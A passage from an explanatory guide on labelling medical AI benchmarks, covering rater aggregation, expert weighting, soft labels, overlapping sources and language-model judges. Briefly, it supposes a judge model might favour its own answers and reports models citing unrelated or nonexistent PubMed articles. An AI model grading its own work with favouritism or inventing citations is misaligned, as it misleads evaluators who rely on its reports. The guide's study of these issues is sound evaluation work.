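2. Treat those probabilities as correct and estimate how often each rater votes yes on harmful drugs and on harmless ones. A drug with a probability of 70% counts as 0.7 of a harmful drug and 0.3 of a harmless one. The average probability becomes the estimate of prevalence.
3. Recalculate each drug's probability. Start with the odds implied by the prevalence, and for each rater multiply by the chance of that vote if the drug is harmful, divided by the chance of that vote if it is harmless.
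4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose the estimated prevalence is 20%, or odds of 0.25. Two lenient raters each vote yes on 90% of harmful drugs and 40% of harmless ones, and a strict rater votes yes on 80% of harmful drugs and 5% of harmless ones. If the lenient raters vote yes on a drug and the strict one votes no, a majority vote labels it harmful. Under the algorithm, each yes multiplies the odds by 0.90 / 0.40, or 2.25, and the no multiplies them by 0.20 / 0.95, or 0.21. The final odds are 0.27, so the drug has a 21% chance of being harmful.

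The gain can be large when raters' errors differ in this way. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) describes a simulation in which three raters labeled each item and tended to miss positives. The algorithm recovered 88.1% of the true labels, compared with 79.4% for a majority vote. However, 2 of the 12 simulated raters were wrong more often than right, and in a separate simulation without such raters the advantage was only 3.0 to 3.5 points. Each run also had 1,500 items, whereas a benchmark of 50 drugs with 10 harmful ones would provide only ten drugs from which to estimate each rater's miss rate.

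The algorithm assumes that, once the true answer is fixed, one rater's error is independent of another's. This assumption fails when raters share a misconception. Suppose raters A and B learned the same wrong rule and always give identical answers, which are right 80% of the time. Rater C errs independently and is right 90% of the time. If errors were independent, A and B could agree on everything only if neither ever made a mistake, so the algorithm estimates that both are perfect. C agrees with them on 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of questions, so the algorithm estimates that C is wrong 26% of the time. The final labels are A's and B's answers, each with a stated probability of 100%, although one in five is wrong. C has no influence on the labels despite being the most accurate rater.

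Adding raters does not necessarily reduce errors. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) proves that a method that assumes raters are independent can keep getting a fixed share of labels wrong however many raters it has, even if every rater is better than chance. In the paper's three-rater example, such a method assigns the wrong label a probability close to 1 even when given each rater's correct error rates. On real votes, Kohli found that the Dawid-Skene algorithm did slightly worse than a majority vote on the main set of questions (70.7% against 72.0%) and slightly better on another.

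Medical statisticians use the same model, which they call latent class analysis, to study diagnostic tests when there is no gold standard, a test that settles the diagnosis. The disease is the hidden, or "latent", class, and the tests take the place of the raters. Three yes-or-no tests can give eight patterns of results. The frequencies of those patterns add up to 100%, so the eighth follows from the other seven. The model also has seven unknowns, which are the prevalence and each test's sensitivity and specificity. Three tests are therefore just enough to estimate everything, but they leave no data for checking whether the errors are independent.

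Two tests supply only three numbers for five unknowns, so the analyst needs outside information. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used only two raters, both language models, and started the algorithm from 400 human labels. An evaluator of medical answers could start from labels for a few drugs that have unusually good evidence.

With more raters, the analyst can add terms for shared errors. Balasubramanian and colleagues did this, and their method outperformed the older ones on three real datasets. But Albert and Dodd warned in 2004 that estimates of a test's accuracy can depend on which form of dependence the analyst assumes, and that the data often cannot show which form is right.

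Xu and colleagues used a latent class model with such a term to decide whether interviews contained enough evidence to assess particular symptoms of depression. The model matched the consensus of human annotators on 76.5% of a 120-item sample, compared with 73.1% for the most common vote, a difference of about four items. On test items with known answers, the model was wrong more often than the most common vote. It also had little data, because three language models supplied 5,240 judgments on 2,744 items, fewer than two per item.

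### Testing the experts first

An evaluator can measure experts' reliability directly instead of inferring it from their agreement. Roger Cooke's classical model does this for estimates of quantities, such as the number of liver injuries per 10,000 users. The experts first answer "seed questions", whose answers the evaluator knows or will soon learn but they don't. For each question, they give a low value that they think the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, a middle value that it is equally likely to fall above or below, and a high value that it has a 5% chance of exceeding.

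The calibration score measures how well the true answers fit these percentages. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) gives the formula, which produces the following scores for three invented experts who each answered 20 seed questions.

| Expert | Truth below low value | Low to middle | Middle to high | Above high value | Calibration score |
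|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 1.00 |
| B | 2 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 0.62 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.0001 |

Expert C is badly overconfident, since half the true answers fell outside ranges that should have contained 90% of them.

The second score, informativeness, is higher for narrower ranges. Without it, experts could do well by giving ranges too wide to be useful. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if calibration is below a cut-off. The evaluator then uses these weights to average the experts' probability distributions on the real question. Calibration usually affects the weight far more than informativeness does, because even large changes in an expert's ranges have only a modest effect on informativeness (*Evaluation of a Performance-Based Expert Elicitation*).

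Experts are worth testing, since *Expert Elicitation* reports that fewer than a third of the individual experts in 33 applications of the model were statistically accurate. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, examined 49 studies with 530 experts and 580 seed questions. When they shuffled answers among panel members to see whether the differences between experts could be luck, real panels varied far more than shuffled ones. They also set the weights using 80% of each study's seed questions and tested them on the rest. The weighted combination scored higher than an equally weighted one in 42 of the 49 studies.

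That result is less decisive than it appears. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) makes two objections to an earlier comparison: it measured success with the same formula that sets the weights, and it used the same questions to set the weights and to test them. Holding back 20% of the questions answers the second objection but not the first. The weighted combinations' advantage came from narrower ranges, and on calibration alone they did slightly worse than equal weights, averaging 0.43 against 0.54.

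The weights also made only a modest difference to single best estimates. Compared with a simple average of the experts' middle values, predictions were 46% closer to the truth when Cooke and colleagues combined the experts' full distributions with equal weights, and 65% closer when they used performance weights. By their measure, the typical error was about 12% smaller with performance weights than with equal weights. Most of the improvement came from asking experts for ranges and combining the full distributions.

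Where evidence is sparse, the main obstacle is finding good seed questions. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) notes that questions from the experts' own field are preferable but may be harder to write. An evaluator can easily find questions with known answers about common drugs, but an expert who does well on them may know little about a reaction with three published cases.

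"Known" answers taken from a thin literature can also be skewed. *A comparison of two methods for expert elicitation in health technology assessments* describes a study that allowed for uncertainty in the published evidence by comparing experts with it 10,000 times and weighting each expert by how often he or she was closest. This weighting does not correct skew in the published figure, so if published cases exaggerate a harm, the experts who share the exaggeration will get the most weight.

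A better seed question has an answer that nobody knows yet. *World Health Organization Estimates of the Relative Contributions of Food* treats this as the model case. For rare liver injuries, the evaluator could ask experts to predict figures from hospital records that nobody has analysed. But if all 20 questions come from one hospital system that misses many injuries, every expert will seem to overestimate the risk. Calleo shows that the standard score does not account for such dependence between questions. In three social science studies, 18 to 21 related seed questions carried about as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. In simulations, the standard test rejected up to 68% of well-calibrated experts when it should have rejected 5%.

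### Keeping the disagreement in the label

Voting and weighting usually produce a single answer, which hides how close the decision was. Haggenmüller, Wies and colleagues (2025), in *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists' diagnosis of melanoma*, report that at least five pathologists agreed on 720 of 792 cases, but the whole panel agreed on only 424. A majority label makes the 296 cases where at least five but not all agreed look as certain as the unanimous ones.

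A soft label keeps this information by recording a probability for each possible answer. In *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth*, Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023) studied photographs of skin conditions for which dermatologists had ranked possible diagnoses from a list of 419. In one case, three of six dermatologists ranked haemangioma, a harmless growth of blood vessels, first or joint first. Two ranked melanoma, a dangerous cancer, first or joint first, including one who tied it with haemangioma. The remaining two ranked other conditions first.

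The usual way to combine such rankings gives a condition 1 point for each first place, 1/2 for each second and 1/3 for each third, then divides each condition's points by the total. If tied conditions each get the full points for their rank, haemangioma receives 3.5 of about 11.7 points and melanoma 3.3. The soft label is 30% haemangioma, 29% melanoma and 41% other conditions, and an evaluator who kept only the top answer would record haemangioma.

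Stutz and colleagues compared two models that each listed three diagnoses for this case. Both lists included haemangioma, so both models would be right under the single label, but only model B also listed melanoma. To account for doubt about the soft label, they used statistical models to generate many plausible versions of it and checked how often each list contained the version's leading diagnosis. Model A's list contained it 52% or 70% of the time, depending on the statistical model, and model B's 99% or 100% of the time. The leading diagnosis was in substantial doubt for at least a quarter of the cases in the whole test set.

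The soft label's 29% for melanoma is a share of ranking points, not the chance that a biopsy would find cancer. A label of 50% for each of two diagnoses is also ambiguous, since it might mean that every expert was undecided or that two confident groups disagreed. Stutz and colleagues discussed some of the most uncertain cases with two dermatologists, who blamed most of the disagreement on missing information or inconclusive images, which are problems that more raters would not fix.

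The method also treats the raters as independent, so six dermatologists with the same misconception would produce a confident soft label for the wrong disease. The evaluator has to choose how much to trust the raters, because the data do not determine it. Keeping each rater's answer alongside the soft label lets others repeat the calculation with different assumptions.

### Comparing a model with the spread of experts

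An evaluator can also check whether the model disagrees with experts more than they disagree with one another, which requires no combined label. *A Survey on Deep Learning for Skin Lesion Segmentation* (2022) traces this idea to a 1997 paper on outlining structures in medical images. *How to Evaluate Medical AI* (Kopanichuk, Anokhin and colleagues, 2025) applied it to diagnoses. Seven resident physicians and eight language models each read 360 doctor-patient conversations and gave up to three diagnoses per conversation. In many of them, an actor or another physician played the patient.

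The average form of their measure divides the model's average agreement with the physicians by the physicians' average agreement with one another. DeepSeek-V3, the best of the eight models, scored 1.15 on first diagnoses. A model would get that score if it agreed with the physicians 46% of the time and they agreed with one another 40% of the time, but also if those figures were 92% and 80%. The ratio therefore doesn't show how often the physicians agree with one another.

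A ratio above 1 does not show that the model is better than the physicians, either. Suppose that on every case 70% of physicians favour one diagnosis and 30% favour another. Two randomly chosen physicians agree 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. A model that always gives the more popular answer agrees with a random physician 70% of the time, so its ratio is 0.70 / 0.58 ≈ 1.21. It would get the same ratio even if the popular answer were always wrong.

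The optimistic form is much easier to pass. It divides the model's agreement with its closest physician by the lowest agreement between any two physicians. Seven physicians make 21 pairs, so one physician who disagrees with the rest can make the test easier for every model. All eight models passed this form on their first diagnosis.

In half of Kopanichuk and colleagues' conversations, the person playing the patient had been given a disease to act out. Comparing answers with the assigned disease would have shown who was right, but the ratios use only the physicians' diagnoses. Errors in deciding whether two diagnoses match also affect the ratios. One of the paper's examples counts pelvic inflammatory disease and interstitial cystitis as the same diagnosis, although they affect different organs.

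A fairer comparison leaves out one expert at a time and tests both that expert and the model against the others. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) uses this method. It requires separate diagnoses from several experts for every case, and only 78 of 716 publicly released cases were usable, partly because the researchers could not always tell which dermatologist had given which diagnosis. Relative measures like this one can show that a model's answers fall within the range of professional opinion, but not whether the whole profession is mistaken.

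### Tracing sources back to the same patients

The evaluator may also have several kinds of source for one label, such as a reference list, a literature review and an expert panel. Suppose that before looking at them, the evaluator gives a drug a 20% chance of being harmful, or odds of 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. All three sources label it harmful. Each is four times as likely to give that label to a harmful drug as to a harmless one, so any one of them alone would multiply the odds by 4.

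If the sources are independent, the final odds are 0.25 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 16, and the probability is 16/17, or 94%. If all three rest on the same case reports, the second and third add no evidence, and counting them separately would overstate the probability. The odds are then 0.25 × 4 = 1, and the probability is 50%.

Sources that share evidence can also outweigh a source that disagrees with them. Suppose the list and the panel label the drug harmful because of the same case reports, while a hospital study finds no increase in injuries and divides the odds by 4. A majority vote labels the drug harmful. Treating all three sources as independent gives a 50% probability of harm. Counting the case reports only once gives odds of 0.25 × 4 / 4 = 0.25, or 20%, the evaluator's starting probability.

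To find such overlaps, the evaluator can trace each source back to its original observations.

1. List everything each source cites for the claim, and follow the citations until they reach actual patients, a trial or a set of health records. Ask panel members what they relied on.
2. Record identifying details for each observation, such as the patient's age and sex, the country, the dates, the dose and the outcome. One patient may appear in a journal, a regulator's database and a later case series.
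3. Make a table with a row for each observation and a column for each source.
4. Group the observations that could share an error, and let each group change the odds once.

For an invented drug, the table might look like this.

| Original observation | Reference list | Review | Expert panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case report, woman aged 61, Spain, 2009 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Case report, man aged 48, Japan, 2014 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
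| Hospital records of 40,000 users, Denmark | No | Yes | No |

The three sources count as two bodies of evidence, the hospital records and the two case reports. The case reports describe different patients, but they count as one body because both went through the same publication process. If each body of evidence multiplies the odds by 4, starting odds of 1 to 4 become 4 to 1, a probability of 80%.

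Duplicates are not always obvious. The two FAERS studies by Ha, Jung and their colleagues, for example, appear to share 50 cases. Images need checking too. In *Towards Reliable Dermatology Evaluation Benchmarks*, Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues (2023) removed near duplicates from six collections of skin images used for testing.

Sometimes an evaluator cannot trace a claim any further because a source gives no references or an expert cannot remember where a belief came from. The evaluator can then do the calculation twice, once assuming the untraceable source is independent and once assuming it adds nothing. If the label is the same both times, the missing information doesn't matter. If the probability could be anywhere from 50% to 94%, and the evaluator requires 90% for a positive label, the label should be "unresolved".

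Two sources can share the same error even when they cover different patients. For example, the misleading signal that Lo Re and colleagues found for an anti-nausea drug could appear again in a second hospital database. A well-documented case in which the injury returned when the patient was given the drug again would better support a "harmful" label, because existing liver disease is less likely to explain the recurrence.

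## Using language models to make labels and to grade against them

Expert panels and literature reviews are slow, so evaluators increasingly use language models for parts of the work. A model can draft a label from a document, decide whether a free-text answer matches a label, or decide whether an answer is correct without any label. A model that grades another model's answers, with or without a label, is called a model judge. Each of these three jobs produces a less independent result than the one before it, because less outside evidence constrains the model.

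| Job | What the model works from | What limits its errors |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting a label | A document, such as a case report | A person can compare the draft with the document before anyone tests a model |
| Matching an answer to a label | The answer and the label | The label, although the model decides how close an answer has to be |
| Judging without a label | The question and the answer | Only the model's own knowledge |

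Suppose a model has wrongly learned that the antibiotic nitrofurantoin cannot cause cirrhosis. If it drafts a label from a report of a patient who developed cirrhosis from the drug, it can repeat the error only by contradicting the report, and a doctor who reads the report can catch that. If it grades answers against the label "cirrhosis", the error can affect only borderline cases, such as an answer that mentions scarring. If it grades without a label, it will mark the right answer wrong and give credit to every model that makes the same error.

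### Drafting a label from a document

Radiologists write a report on each scan, and researchers use language models to turn those reports into yes-or-no labels for testing diagnostic systems. *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations* (2025) simulates how mistakes in such labels distort the test. Take 10,000 patients, of whom 1,000 have a disease, and a diagnostic system that is always right. If the labelling model finds every ill patient but also labels 10% of the healthy ones as ill, it produces 1,000 correct positive labels and 900 false ones. The perfect system says yes to only 1,000 of those 1,900 patients, so its sensitivity appears to be 53%. If the labelling model mislabels 5% of healthy patients, the figure is 69%. (The abstract pairs 53% with the 5% error rate, which is a slip.)

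When a disease is common, the labelling model's missed cases distort the results more, lowering the system's apparent specificity. The paper therefore recommends matching the prompt to the prevalence. For a rare finding, the prompt should make the model less likely to label a case positive.

The simulation assumes that the labelling model and the diagnostic system make unrelated mistakes. If they make the same mistakes, the diagnostic system will outscore a perfect system, as would a system that copied OMOP's mistakes.

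Experts who check draft labels may want to change many of them. In Wei, Flanders and colleagues (2026), *RSNA Large Language Model Benchmark Dataset for Chest Radiographs of Cardiothoracic Disease*, GPT-4o extracted the abnormal findings from radiologists' reports, and a smaller model sorted them into 12 labels, such as lung nodule. Seventeen chest radiologists then reviewed 1,000 X-rays, with three radiologists assigned to each. They saw the image and the draft labels, but not the original report. For 619 of the X-rays, at least two of the three did not fully accept the draft. This count includes votes of "agree mostly", so it overstates how often the drafts were badly wrong. The radiologists also often disagreed with one another about airspace opacity, a common label.

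Only the 381 X-rays with an accepted draft were eligible for the benchmark, which uses 200 of them. This rule probably removes many difficult cases, which are especially useful for testing models, according to the paper. An X-ray with a wrong draft was excluded even if all three radiologists agreed on the correction. The radiologists' notes were complete enough to produce a majority list of findings for 681 X-rays, apparently including about 300 with a corrected draft. Adding those X-rays would have made the benchmark less dependent on what two language models got right.

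### Experts who edit a draft instead of writing a label

The radiologists did not approve every draft, but they may still have accepted too many. No comparison group of radiologists labeled the same X-rays without seeing drafts.

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) ran that comparison on a different task. They recruited 410 online workers to tag quotations from community conversations. The main set had 200 quotations about COVID-19 and vaccination, with 20 possible tags and five workers per quotation. The reference label included each tag that at least three workers chose. Some workers saw tags suggested by GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, and others saw no suggestions.

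The researchers then graded GPT-4's tags against both sets of labels using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a model misses tags or adds wrong ones. The same GPT-4 tags scored 0.47 against the labels from unaided workers and 0.79 against the labels from workers who had seen GPT-4's suggestions. Seeing the suggestions did not save workers time, although those who saw them also had to answer an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were.

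The suggestions also made the labels look more reliable. The share of GPT-4's proposed tags that all five workers chose rose from 8% without the suggestions to between 28% and 38% with them, depending on how the screen displayed them. An evaluator who saw only the higher agreement might think the workers had reached it independently.

Experts can be swayed too, although specialists reading a blood test might be harder to sway than these workers, who had no special expertise and whose tags were a matter of interpretation. *The LLM Effect* (Choi, Akter and colleagues, 2024) found that expert annotators' agreement with a model rose from 43.9% to 71.5% when they could see its suggestions. Radiologists also make more errors when an AI system gives them a wrong result than when they read the image without AI.

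The evaluator can measure the anchoring through staged unblinding, in which experts label a random sample before they see the drafts. The evaluator can also plant errors. Suppose 20 of 200 drafts are deliberately wrong, and the reviewers correct 14 of those, missing 30%. If the sample labeled without drafts suggests that 18 of the other 180 are wrong too, the reviewers would miss about five of them at the same rate. They may miss more if the planted errors are easier to spot than real ones.

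### One model as author, contestant and judge

Matching an answer to a label is easier than knowing the right answer, but it still takes judgment. In OGCaReBench, the benchmark of unusual treatment decisions, the judge must reject answers that mention the label's procedure without making it the main recommendation, and vague answers when the label is specific. GPT-5.2 extracted the labels from the case reports, answered the questions, and then judged the answers. It came first with 56.0%, and the runner-up scored 51.8%, a gap of about 27 of the 639 questions.

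The physicians' 93% agreement with GPT-5.2's verdicts supports its judgments of whether answers matched the labels, but doesn't show that the labels were correct. If a case report described a harmful treatment and a model recommended the same one, a physician would have to agree that the two matched.

We also can't tell from the 93% whether GPT-5.2 favours its own answers, because Lee and colleagues spread the 100 verdicts evenly across nine models, and only about 11 concerned answers from GPT-5.2. If 7% of all verdicts are wrong, each model has about 45 wrong ones, more than the 27 questions separating first and second place. Those errors could create GPT-5.2's lead only if they mostly went in its favour. There is no evidence that they do, but 11 verdicts are too few to rule it out. The physicians were also reviewing verdicts that GPT-5.2 had already given, so anchoring may have raised the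 93%.

GPT-5.2 may also have had an advantage because it had chosen which step in each case report was the important one. When it later answered the question, it may have made the same choice for the same reasons. The evaluator could check for this by having a different developer's model extract the labels for a sample of reports, and could check for favouritism by having that model regrade the answers. If GPT-5.2 kept its lead in both checks, its three roles would be much less of a concern.

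### Three model judges and a hospital panel

*Can LLMs Accurately Score Medical Diagnoses and Clinical Reasoning?* (Rouillard, Mundia and colleagues, 2026) tested model judges on 300 real cases from South African public hospitals. For each case, a panel of two specialists in internal medicine or paediatrics studied the records separately, then met to agree on a diagnosis, a list of alternatives and their reasoning. The panel then scored one language model's attempt at the case from 1 to 5 on four points: the diagnosis, the alternatives, the reasoning and the patient's safety if doctors acted on it. The panels also scored 30 diagnoses by the patients' treating doctors, bringing the total to 330.

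The three judges were Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, all since replaced by newer models. They were given the panel's diagnosis and reasoning to treat as correct, and they scored 3,334 diagnoses on the same scales. Rouillard and colleagues averaged the three scores and called the result the jury's score. They also had second panels score 30 of the language models' diagnoses, using the same information as the judges, to see how much doctors differ.

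| Compared with the first panel | Model jury | Second human panels |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses compared | 330 | 30 |
| Average score for diagnosis | 0.89 points lower | 0.40 points lower |
| Average score for safety | 0.93 points lower | 0.10 points lower |
| Rank correlation for diagnosis | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| Rank correlation for safety | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| Severe risks missed | 4.2% | 16.7% |

A rank correlation of 1 means two raters put the answers in the same order, and 0 means their orders are unrelated. The jury was stricter than the first panel but ordered the answers fairly similarly. The second panels' correlations are very uncertain because they come from so few cases. The 0.40, for instance, is compatible with anything from 0.07 to 0.67. On the 30 diagnoses that both had scored, the jury's order still tended to be closer to the first panel's.

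The result for severe risks is the most striking but the least secure. Rouillard and colleagues counted a miss when the first panel gave a diagnosis 1 or 2 for safety and another rater scored it at least three points higher. The jury's miss rate of 4.2% corresponds to 4 misses among about 95 dangerous diagnoses. The second panels' rate of 16.7% comes from at most two misses, either one in six or two in twelve, and one fewer would have reduced it to 0% or 8%. The researchers estimate a probability of about 96% that the jury's true rate is lower than the second panels'. Their calculation assumes, before seeing the data, that every error rate is equally likely, and in a sample this small that assumption alone raises the second panels' expected rate above 20%.

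Strict scoring also makes misses rarer. A judge that gave every diagnosis a 1 for safety would never miss a severe risk, but its scores would be useless. The jury scored safety almost a point lower than the panel on average, so it was less likely to score a diagnosis three points too high.

Some of the misses may not have been errors by the judges. In one case, the panel marked a diagnosis as dangerous for omitting tuberculosis, although the diagnosis had included it. In another, the panel's concern depended on the patient's age, which the judges did not have.

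### Calibrating the judges

Rouillard and colleagues corrected the strictness with isotonic regression, which replaces each of a judge's scores with the panel score it typically corresponds to, without reversing the judge's order. Suppose the diagnoses that a judge scored 1, 2, 3 and 4 received average panel scores of 2.0, 3.2, 3.0 and 4.3. The averages for 2 and 3 are in the wrong order, so the method combines those two groups of diagnoses, and both scores become 3.1 if the groups are the same size. The judge's 1 becomes 2.0 and its 4 becomes 4.3.

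The researchers fitted a separate conversion for each judge and each of the four scales. They tested the conversions by fitting them on four-fifths of the diagnoses and applying them to the remaining fifth, in rotation. The average gap between jury and panel disappeared. The typical error for the diagnosis score fell from about 1.4 points to 1.0, which is still large on a scale from 1 to 5. Calibrated scores are therefore better for comparing averages across many answers than for deciding whether a particular answer is safe.

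Calibration left the rank correlations almost unchanged, as expected, because it treats all diagnoses with the same score alike. If a judge gives a good and a dangerous diagnosis the same 4, both will still have the same score after calibration. Raising the scores could also turn some near misses into misses. The 4.2% comes from scores before calibration, so an evaluator who plans to use calibrated scores should count severe misses again. The method also needs human scores, so it reduces a panel's work but does not replace the panel.

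### Judges that make the same mistakes

Using three judges from three companies did little to reduce severe misses. The judges missed 3.2%, 5.3% and 7.4% of the dangerous diagnoses. If their mistakes had been independent, at least two of them would have missed the same diagnosis less than once in 95 cases, but this happened five times. Averaging their scores gave a miss rate of 4.2%, slightly worse than the 3.2% for o3 alone. Agreement among these judges is weaker evidence than it appears, as it was for the nine models that were worth about two independent votes.

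Rouillard and colleagues found no clear sign that judges favoured their own company's models. The judges scored those models' diagnoses at most 0.041 points higher than expected, which could be due to chance. This is reassuring, but the judges were given the panel's diagnosis, which leaves less room for favouritism than judging without a label. The test also compared judges with one another, so it could not detect a preference that all three shared.

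The judges were useful for finding doubtful labels. Before the panels met, the researchers had the judges score models' diagnoses using the ward doctors' diagnosis as the truth. They sent the panels many of the cases in which every model had scored badly. The lower the jury's safety score, the more likely the panel was to reject the ward diagnosis. Panels rejected 137 of the 300 ward diagnoses, but that isn't the hospitals' error rate because the researchers had looked for suspicious cases. An evaluator with a large set of copied labels could use the same method to decide which ones an expert should check first.

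### Judging with no label

To measure how well a model judges without a label, researchers need questions whose answers they know and the judge does not. Medicine offers few such questions where evidence is sparse, so the clearest test comes from solar energy. Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026), in *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, used 755 questions about perovskite solar cells. The answers were quantities such as the median efficiency of a group of devices or the number of papers that met some condition, computed from 45,441 records of experimental devices.

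Six systems, all built on the small open model Qwen3-14B, produced 4,530 answers, of which 20.4% were correct. One system answered from memory, four searched the literature, and one could also query the database of records. Three judges graded every answer under three conditions: with the computed reference answer, with the passages and query results the system had used, and with only the question and answer. The strongest judge was Claude Opus 5.5, a current model.

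| Judge | What it received | Kappa with the computed truth | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Reference answer | 0.982 | 0.1% | 2.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Retrieved material | 0.576 | 8.9% | 33.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Question and answer only | 0.557 | 11.1% | 30.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | Reference answer | 0.673 | 10.3% | 16.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | Retrieved material | 0.226 | 30.1% | 40.9% |
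| Qwen3-14B | Question and answer only | 0.087 | 45.7% | 41.1% |

With the reference answer, Opus was almost perfect. Without it, Opus gave the right verdict 84.9% of the time, but a judge that rejected every answer would have been right 79.6% of the time. The passages barely helped because a judge cannot check a median across hundreds of papers by reading at most eight excerpts. Questions about a single paper were also hard, because papers report many devices and an answer could give a real figure for the wrong device. Even with the passages, Opus accepted 30% of the wrong answers to these questions.

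Little of this showed in the overall score. With the retrieved material, Opus graded 20.8% of answers as correct, very close to the true 20.4%, because it rejected nearly as many right answers as it accepted wrong ones. On another set of answers, these errors might not cancel out.

Opus was least reliable when grading the system that could query the database. Without the reference, it accepted 46.6% of that system's wrong answers and estimated its accuracy at 66.4%, when the true figure was 52.6%. For the systems that only searched the literature, it accepted between 6% and 11% of wrong answers. When Opus could see the queries and their results, it accepted 26.0% of the database system's wrong answers, because it could then detect errors such as calculating a mean when the question asked for a median.

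Without the reference, the smaller judges, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-8B, both wrongly gave first place to the system that answered from memory, although only 4.2% of its answers were correct. Qwen3-14B was judging answers it had written itself, but that can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen3-8B accepted even more of that system's wrong answers (91.3% against 67.9%).

Han and colleagues calculate their answers exactly, but from records that can be wrong, so calling the answers absolute truth is a slight overstatement. An audit found 13 doubtful records that affected six of the 755 answers, and leaving out those six questions hardly changed the results. A larger uncertainty is how well the findings transfer to medicine. "How often does this drug injure the liver?" resembles the solar questions because the answer depends on more patients than a short set of abstracts can cover. A judge may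 do better on "Has anyone reported this reaction?", because a single abstract can be enough to show that the answer is yes.

### When medical judges have nothing to check against

Medical studies have found similar problems. In *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025) had three small models label answers to invented mental health questions, for example by whether each answer advised the patient to seek medical care. Agreement between the models averaged a kappa of 0.118. The figure is low partly because one category was so rare that two models could agree on 97.58% of answers and still have a kappa of zero. But labels from two of the models also supported opposite conclusions, both statistically significant, about whether patients who wrote with little detail were told to seek care more often. These models were weak even for 2025, and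 stronger ones would probably agree more.

Liu and colleagues recommend using several judges and publishing how much they agree. Low agreement is a useful warning, but high agreement is less informative because judges can miss the same things, as in the South African study.

A judge that sees only the text of an answer cannot detect some errors. In *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI*, Ahmed, Dusanic and colleagues (2026) asked models about rare neuromuscular diseases and told them to cite articles by PubMed number. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, gave 577 different numbers, of which 15.3% belonged to relevant articles, 78.9% belonged to real articles on unrelated subjects, and 5.9% matched no article. Three neurologists rated the researchers' own system, which draws its citations from a checked database, clearly higher for verifiability than the alternatives. Model judges without access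 to PubMed did not detect this difference. A program that looks up each number would have caught the nonexistent articles, and a judge that could read the abstracts would have caught most of the irrelevant ones.

A judge without a label can still help an evaluator choose which answers experts should read. In the solar study, about 62% of the answers that Opus accepted after seeing only the question and answer were correct, compared with about 8% of those it rejected. If experts have time to check only some answers, they could check all the accepted ones and a random sample of the rejected ones. The sample matters because the rejected answers included about 280 correct ones, nearly a third of all the correct answers.

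## How errors in the labels change a model's score

Experts rarely have time to check every label, so some are still wrong when the evaluator calculates a model's score. These errors usually lower the score of a model whose mistakes are unrelated to them, and they can raise the score of a model that makes the same mistakes.

### Unrelated mistakes and shared mistakes

Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions with a true accuracy of *a*, and a fraction *e* of the labels are wrong. If the model's errors are independent of the errors in the labels, an answer can match its label in two ways. Both can be right, with probability *a*(1 − *e*), or both can be wrong, with probability (1 − *a*)*e*, because a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer. The measured score *s* is therefore

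*s* = *a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e*

If questions have two possible answers and 20% of the labels are wrong, a model with a true accuracy of 90% scores 0.72 + 0.02 = 74%, and one with a true accuracy of 80% scores 0.64 + 0.04 = 68%. The better model's lead shrinks from 10 points to 6. If the models answer separate sets of questions, the evaluator needs about four and a half times as many questions to detect the smaller lead. When questions have many possible answers, a wrong answer seldom matches a wrong label, so the scores fall close to 72% and 64%.

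If the weaker model errs on exactly the 20% of questions with wrong labels, and gives the same wrong answers as those labels, it scores 100% and beats the better model by 26 points.

Most models fall between these cases. If *o* is the fraction of questions on which the model and the label are both wrong, then

*s* = *a* − *e* + 2*o*

The score equals the true accuracy when *o* is half of *e*. Label errors therefore raise a model's score if the model repeats more than half of them, and lower the score if it repeats fewer.

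Medical researchers face the same problem when they judge a new test against an older, imperfect one. In *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests*, Obradović (2022) calculated the range of possible accuracy for the new test without assuming anything about how the two tests' errors are related. In one example, the older test is right 90% of the time and the new test agrees with it 90% of the time. The new test's true accuracy could be anywhere from 80%, if it repeats all of the older test's errors, to 100%, if it repeats none. If it is at least as likely to repeat an error as to avoid it, the range narrows to 80% to 90%, and the measured score of 90% is the highest its true accuracy could be. That assumption is plausible for a language model that learned from the case reports on which the labels are based.

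The distortion can be large in practice. In the study behind its US emergency authorization, a rapid COVID-19 test appeared to miss 15.4% of infections compared with PCR, a laboratory test. But PCR also misses infections when the swab picks up no virus, and a rapid test on a similar swab will probably miss the same ones. Obradović assumes that PCR detects 90 of every 100 infections and gives no false positives. The rapid test would then detect about 76 of those 90 and few or none of the other ten, so it would have missed between 20% and 23.9% of all infections.

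### How well an expert would score

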